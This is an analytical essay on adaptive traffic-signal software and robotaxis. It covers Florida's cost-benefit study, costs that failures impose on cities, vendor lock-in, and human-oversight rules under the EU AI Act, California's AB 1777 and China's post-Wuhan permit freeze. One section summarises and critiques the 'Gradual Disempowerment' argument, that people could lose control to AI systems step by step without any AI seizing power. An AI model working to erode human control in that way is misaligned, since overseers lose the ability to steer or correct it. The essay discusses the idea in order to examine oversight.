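Savings on signal retiming therefore can't justify the purchase alone. The case also depends on saving drivers time and on reducing complaints to staff. FHWA's *Adaptive Signal Control* presents the reduction in complaints as a further benefit.

### What Florida's evaluation counted

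The state of Florida paid for an unusually thorough check of that case. Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues (2019), in *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida*, compared traffic on eight main roads before and after adaptive signals were installed. They valued an hour of personal travel at $14.20 and an hour of business travel at $26.50, then added savings in fuel and pollution.

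| Road | Cost per junction | Total cost | First-year benefit, without crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 17/92, DeLand | $30,000 | $150,000 | $4.04 million |
| 66th Street, Pinellas | $32,871 | $394,452 | $5.45 million |
| University Parkway, Sarasota and Manatee | $36,500 | $657,000 | $4.88 million |
| 23rd Street, Panama City | $40,000 | $360,000 | $1.82 million |
| Panama City Beach Parkway | $45,000 | $450,000 | $3.45 million |
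| SR 70, Manatee | $45,350 | $997,700 | −$0.26 million |
| Van Fleet Drive, Bartow | $96,400 | $482,000 | −$0.49 million |
| Newberry Road, Gainesville | Not given | Not given | Left out |

In total, $3.5 million of spending produced $18.9 million of benefits in the first year, or $5.40 per dollar spent. Including the benefit from fewer crashes raises the return to $12.80 per dollar, but 90% of that safety benefit comes from 66th Street. The study values a death at $10.23 million, so about two fewer deaths on 66th Street would account for nearly all of the street's safety benefit.

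The $5.40 is probably too high as well. The calculation leaves out a road in Gainesville, where the system was removed after traffic got worse. It counts only the time saved along main roads, although queues on side streets grew by 17% on average. Researchers also measured each road on only two days before and two days after, sometimes in different seasons. At Panama City Beach, a resort, they compared October with February. Even so, the benefits would have to be overstated several times over for the programme as a whole to have lost money.

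The evaluation leaves out the cost of a failure and the cost of keeping the old timing plans usable. Some ordinary running costs also surprised the agencies. DeLand had trouble finding money for maintenance, and Sarasota pulled employees away from other work to finish the installation. The researchers recommend at least five days of training and regular checks of cameras and detectors, so an agency that buys adaptive signals to save on staff may save less than it expected.

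### Ten seconds a day against one bad day

An illustrative calculation shows how much a rare failure can matter. Suppose adaptive signals save ten seconds on each of a city's one million daily trips, and an hour is worth $20, close to the middle of Florida's two values. The annual benefit is

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600 × $20 × 365 = about $20 million

Now suppose the system fails for one day and adds an hour to every trip. That day costs

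1,000,000 × 1 × $20 = $20 million

One such day a year cancels the whole benefit. If it happens once in ten years, the average cost is $2 million a year, which is still far less than the benefit. This calculation should include only delay caused by the software, because a blackout would also slow a city with fixed signal timing.

The result also depends on the stored signal plans that take over when the adaptive software stops. Suppose a city with 1,000 signals spends $1 million a year retiming these plans. If good plans halve the extra delay on a bad day, they save $10 million each time, so the spending is worthwhile if bad days come more often than once in ten years. A finance committee would see the $1 million in every budget but might wait nine years for any return. If it cut the spending, drivers would notice no difference until the adaptive software stopped. Plans get about 3% worse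 each year, according to British guidance, so after a decade without retiming they would be roughly 30% worse.

The calculation also treats an hour's delay as equal to 360 savings of ten seconds. Most people hardly notice ten seconds, but an hour's delay can make them miss a flight. And $20 an hour is a poor measure of the harm from delaying an ambulance.

### When someone else pays

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. When a robotaxi gets stuck, the passenger's fare doesn't cover the time of the police officer who moves it. San Francisco's emergency director said responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Briefly's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. At the March 2026 hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the cars relied too much on first responders,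 SFCTA reports. City supervisors also asked Waymo to join public agencies in planning for future emergencies, with money from a federal grant.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that the burden extends beyond blackouts. Waymo staff have asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out, and responders sometimes found drunk riders asleep in the back. Waymo says it has cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

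The wages involved can be small. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, the 2 hours and 36 minutes dispatchers spent on calls to Waymo during the blackout would cost about $160. The larger problem, for which nobody bills Waymo, is that dispatchers on hold are less available for other emergencies.

The same gap affects how many remote assistants a company hires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet needs 30 extra assistants to handle two peak days a year. Keeping them on duty around the clock at $30 an hour costs $7.9 million a year. Without them, each peak day costs the company $1 million in lost fares and refunds, and costs everyone else $10 million. If C is the annual cost of the extra staff, p the number of peak days, L the company's loss per day and E everyone else's, then

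the company saves money by hiring them if C < p × L

the city and company together gain if C < p × (L + E)

The company doesn't hire the staff because they would cost it $7.9 million and save it only $2 million. They would save $22 million if everyone's losses were counted. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would have a reason to prevent that damage, perhaps by a cheaper method than hiring, such as cars that send fewer queries.

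A small fine wouldn't be enough. A hypothetical fine of $1,000 for each of the 63 retrievals after San Francisco's blackout would total $63,000. Maxwell reports that Los Angeles officials are backing penalties for robotaxis that block traffic, but their effect would depend heavily on the amount. The threat of losing a permit might matter more, because it could raise the company's own loss far above $1 million.

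### What a city needs to keep

A city that depends on a supplier can find it hard to leave a bad system. The company that times the signals may also hold the only record of how well they work. If the city loses that data when the contract ends, it has to count its traffic again before it can write new signal plans or check another supplier's claims.

In a contract document, the City of San José in California proposes buying separate performance-monitoring software for 101 junctions on ten main roads. The software would collect detailed data so that staff could see whether a timing change worked. It also comes from a commercial supplier, but a state can build its own. Utah's transport department has monitored its signals with its own program since 2012. In a survey published by the National Academies, Minnesota and Georgia list both Utah's program and a commercial one.

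A city's ability to inspect a system's decisions can depend on which version it buys. Elefteriadou and colleagues describe three packages of SynchroGreen, one of the two products tested in Florida. They list detailed reports and a log of the system's calculations for the Premium package, but only a web page for monitoring and control for the economical Lean package, which Gainesville used. A log would help an engineer find out why a side street got too little green time, even without access to the program's code.

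Cities can keep the ability to switch off adaptive traffic control, as Los Angeles has. Its system has separate modes for adaptive control, stored timetables and direct operator control. Engineers set limits on the signal timings and can turn off adaptive changes to cycle, split or offset on selected streets. In Florida, most counties kept their existing controllers when they added adaptive software, which should also make it easier to return to their earlier signal control.

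Being able to switch off an automated system is less useful if nobody remembers how to run the signals without it. The Florida roads where suppliers installed the system and did the first tuning performed better, which is a good reason to let suppliers do this work, but it may leave the city's own staff with less practice. Ann Arbor, Michigan, has used adaptive products from one supplier, Yunex Traffic, since 2003 and has now chosen another, according to Arminas (2025), in *Ann Arbor opts for Yutraffic Fusion*. The city may be satisfied with these products, since its signals have to cope with football days, when its population quadruples. But an engineer hired there in 2004 could have worked a whole career without planning the signals for a football day by hand.

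A city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. In Conway, Arkansas, the city's 58-page tender for adaptive signals, *Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Vendor Services* (2016), devotes more than half its length to a table of system requirements. A city could use such a table to require a full copy of its data and a yearly demonstration that the old plans still run.

### Can control erode one sensible step at a time?

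Each of these purchases can make sense on its own, even if together they leave a city with less control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a much broader version of this argument about economies, cultures and states. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over them even if no AI tries to seize power.

The argument is that such systems serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work. That dependence gives a state, for instance, a reason to keep its workers and taxpayers reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens and deliberate steering gets harder too.

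Competition then pushes organisations to hand over more decisions, because those that insist on close human oversight are slower and lose to those that don't. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, which makes people more dependent on the machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Finally, a loss of influence in one area spreads to others, as when companies that gain from automation use their money to shape the rules.

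A city could lose control of its traffic signals gradually, as in this hypothetical example. In year one, the city installs adaptive signals and trips get faster. In year four, it stops retiming its stored signal plans. In year seven, the engineer who wrote the plans retires, and the city doesn't replace her because there is little left to do. In year twelve, the contract comes up for renewal, and only the current supplier can promise a smooth transition. Nobody decided to give up control, but a council that now wanted to change course would first have to rebuild the plans and expertise the city had let lapse.

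Real traffic departments fit this story only partly. A city with slow signals doesn't go out of business, so competition puts much less pressure on it than on a robotaxi company. After decades of SCOOT, British engineers still set its priorities, and London could move its signals to a new platform. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A poor result was enough to interrupt that progress in Florida.

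Gainesville's decision is also the clearest evidence against the erosion argument, because it shows that a city can take control back. But Gainesville used its old timing until autumn 2014 and removed the new system within five years. Some of the people who knew the old plans probably still worked there, and taking control back would be harder after twenty years.

Suspended robotaxi services are weaker evidence of city control. Waymo stopped its service during the San Francisco blackout, and in May 2026 it suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area and three other places after problems in construction zones. In both cases the company controlled the shutdown. During the blackout, the mayor called a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed, according to Lightsource. The city had tried earlier to get more say. Its transport officials wrote to state regulators in January 2023 asking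 for slower expansion, Fortune (2023) reports, and a later bill that would have let San Francisco cap the number of robotaxis died in the state legislature, according to Hoodline (2026).

Visible failures also give officials a reason to act. Drivers in Gainesville were worse off, and cars in San Francisco blocked fire crews. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about systems that perform well by the usual measures while people lose the ability to direct them. A traffic department whose adaptive signals save every driver ten seconds a day has little reason to find out whether it could still manage traffic without those signals.

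## What the law requires of human oversight

A law could require traffic departments to check that their staff can still take over from the software. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this, but its main duties for traffic software don't start until December 2027. California has set a deadline for moving driverless cars away from emergencies, and China has used its control over permits to stop driverless fleets from growing.

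### Is a green-time optimiser a safety component?

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI meant to work as a safety component in managing road traffic (Annex III, point 2). Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand, override and stop it. At a junction, stopping the software would presumably mean returning to a stored signal plan.

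Whether any of this applies to adaptive signals depends on the meaning of "safety component". An optimiser is meant to cut delay, but a bad one can trap an ambulance in a queue. According to Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, infrastructure is on the list because a failure may endanger life and health "at large scale" and seriously disrupt ordinary life. Gridlock across a city clearly causes such disruption and may also endanger life and health on that scale.

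A component can qualify as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use household gas appliances as an example. Software that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating isn't, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. Software that times green lights can resemble either one, because its failure might only make commuters late or might delay an ambulance.

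In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. Software used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of optimisation, efficiency or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties just by calling its product an efficiency tool.

The Commission's most direct guidance on traffic signals predates that amendment. In May, its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classed a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. It also classed a control system that gives some road users priority as high-risk, because its malfunction could cause gridlock or obstruct emergency services. An analytics platform that suggests ways to improve traffic flow but doesn't directly trigger changes is not high-risk.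 On this reading, an adaptive system that sets its own green times is covered, while a service like Google's Green Light, which leaves the change to an engineer, probably isn't.

The draft's examples are clearer than its reasoning. It leaves out the analytics platform partly because traffic systems can function without it, but a junction with a good stored plan can also function without adaptive control. Under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Yet the platform and the adaptive system could calculate identical green times, and the main difference would be that a person enters the platform's times by hand.

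Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A conflict monitor prevents conflicting green signals, so a supplier could argue that its optimiser cannot cause the crashes that such signals would lead to. But the monitor would not help an ambulance stuck in a queue.

A controller that follows written rules may still fall under the Act. The Omnibus lists AI "based on search and optimisation" among the technologies that official assessors may specialise in. A conventional optimiser could therefore count as AI, although simple automation may not.

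### The same software in two cities

Under the Commission's draft, traffic software is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that the national government has designated a "critical entity", an organisation that provides an essential service. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the combined conditions a "narrow gateway".

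Suppose two neighbouring cities buy the same adaptive system, and their government designates only the larger city's road authority as a critical entity. Only the larger city is then entitled to a system that meets Article 14, even if the smaller city's signals are just as hard to override. The supplier may not know which city's authority is designated, because a critical entity doesn't have to reveal its status. The smaller city can still write the Act's requirements into its contract.

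Suppliers classify their own products, under the supervision of national market authorities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### What applies before December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027. That date still applied in early October 2026.

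If a system is already in service on that date, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that switches on adaptive signals in November 2027 could therefore run them for two years and nine months before Article 14 applied.

Organisations that use AI in control rooms must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", which includes considering the staff's training and the setting in which they use the system. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. A city could meet the duty with a general course on AI in which operators never practise taking over a junction.

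### Why trains follow a different law

Annex III lists road traffic but not railways. AI in trains and signalling comes under the Act mainly through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws. Rail equipment is in Section B of that annex, along with aircraft and road vehicles. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them.

The Act instead amends the sector laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for trains. The Omnibus explains the same arrangement for aviation as a way to avoid interfering with the industry's existing authorities and approval procedures. This argument is reasonable for railways too, since rail engineers were assessing interlockings long before the AI Act existed. The drawback is that nobody can yet say exactly what human oversight the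 rail rules will require for AI.

The Commission's rail example of a safety component is an onboard system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. A dispatching assistant that decides which of two late trains should wait is much less clearly one, because its purpose is to reduce delay and the interlocking blocks its most dangerous mistakes. Such software could fall outside the high-risk class even if dispatchers came to depend on it completely.

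### Two minutes to redirect a fleet

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, deals with driverless cars in traffic and at emergency scenes. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that state regulations based on the bill were due to take effect on 1 July 2026.

The bill lets an emergency official send a company a "geofencing message" that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area, according to the California Legislature's summary. Companies must also keep a dedicated phone line for emergency responders and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

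During San Francisco's December blackout, dispatchers told robotaxi companies at 5:32 pm to keep their cars away from a fire, and one dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to send that order to its cars.

But the deadline is for the company to send the order, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. A car without a connection may never receive the order, which could matter in a failure like the one in Wuhan. Waymo cars that ran out of battery near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July, three days after the rules were due to start, could not have moved even if they had received an order.

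The bill also lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, and the department can change the company's permit because of repeated problems, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author. Critics quoted by Land Line, a trucking magazine, object that the bill doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one.

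None of these duties limits how long a company's staff may take to answer a request from one of its cars. State law now requires emergency lines to be answered within 30 seconds, which helps a firefighter who finds a stopped car but doesn't shorten the queue of requests that caused the car to stop.

### Federal inquiries and local signals

Federal officials have so far questioned remote assistance more than they have regulated it. Senator Markey has called for federal oversight, and the NTSB is investigating the school-bus case in Austin. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order a company to make them.

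The city, county or state agency that operates traffic signals is usually responsible for them. The Federal Highway Administration publishes the national standards for what signals show to drivers, and states such as California add their own manuals. No federal body appears to check, before a city switches on new adaptive software, whether the city's staff can override it. Drivers have to take complaints about how long a light stays green to the local agency, which may then have to ask its supplier.

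In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia and other allied countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends human oversight and a safe way to fail, which for a signal network could mean falling back on stored plans that have been tested. It is voluntary, so its influence depends on whether cities put it into their contracts.

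### What China suspended after Wuhan

China acted faster than the EU or California but explained less. Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April 2026, the day after its cars stopped, according to 凤凰网科技. The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences that month.

The national suspension barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, starting new trials or entering new cities, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. As reported, it didn't order existing fleets in other cities off the road. Three government bodies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review.

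The review ended in late June, and by 23 July China had begun issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. The account relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but later events support it. Passengers could book Apollo Go again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

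The freeze on new permits has therefore ended, at least in several cities. It kept the problem from growing for about three months, which was a stronger response than a fine for each stopped car. But the cause of the Wuhan failure is still unpublished, so a city that accepts robotaxis today can't check whether the review dealt with it. The government is also drafting national rules for highly automated driving.

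### Who must act, how fast and with what proof

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk traffic software | California's AB 1777 | China's response to Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to intervene? | The people overseeing the system | Emergency officials, through the company | Regulators, through permits |
| How fast? | No fixed time | Two minutes for the company to direct its fleet | New permits stopped within a month |
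| With what proof? | The supplier's technical documentation | Police notices, passed on within 72 hours | A safety review, with the cause of the failure undisclosed |
| Who is liable? | Suppliers and operators face penalties | The company receives the notice, but critics say the bill sets no penalty | No public finding of responsibility |

California's deadline is the easiest of these requirements to check, because an inspector only has to compare the time of the message with the time of the company's order. Article 14 is much broader but harder to test, because a control room could have a working stop button and still need 20 minutes to find someone with the authority to press it.

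The evidence required by EU law also mainly concerns design. A supplier's documents can show that an override exists, what it does and how the supplier tested it, but not whether a particular city's night shift could use it during a storm. To check that, an inspector would have to watch the staff take over, preferably after giving them little warning.

None of the three regimes settles who pays for an ordinary traffic jam. Penalties under the AI Act can include fines and warnings, but compensation for victims comes from other laws. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product and covers harm such as injury and property damage. The family of a patient in a delayed ambulance might therefore have a claim, but they would have to show that the software was defective and that the delay caused the harm. Drivers who only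 lost time would probably get nothing under the directive.

### Failures with no faulty system

These laws mostly start from a single product, vehicle or company. That works reasonably well when one supplier provides all the connected parts. The Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if they work together towards a high-risk purpose, partly to stop suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product. If a city bought 25 learning junction controllers as a package, for example, the supplier could not avoid the duties by assessing each one separately.

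Adaptive signals and navigation apps can form a loop that keeps drawing cars to the same street. The draft's rule on combined systems doesn't seem to cover this loop, because the city's signal supplier and the app company share no product or purpose. There may also be no malfunction for an inspector to find, since the signals respond correctly to the queue and the app correctly reports the fastest route.

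California's notices have a similar limit. Each one lists a single car's number plate and the time, place and alleged violation. If 100 cars stopped because of one cloud failure, police could write 100 notices without recording their shared cause. The Department of Motor Vehicles might notice the pattern when the reports arrive, within three days, but the jam would be over by then. The geofencing rule treats the fleet as a whole, but each message goes to one company and can't fix a signal failure or reopen a closed bridge.

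China's suspension covered the whole industry, so it could address faults that several companies share. But it came after the failure, and a review of robotaxis might not examine how they interact with traffic signals, mobile networks and emergency crews.

The EU's directive on critical entities comes closer to addressing the problem than the AI Act does. It requires designated operators to assess risks to their services, including their dependence on other sectors such as electricity and telecommunications. A road authority could use that assessment to examine what would happen if a district lost both its signals and its mobile network while 200 robotaxis were there. To get a reliable answer, it would need the robotaxi company, the network operator and the fire service to take part in the same exercise, but none of the rules compared here clearly obliges all three to do so.
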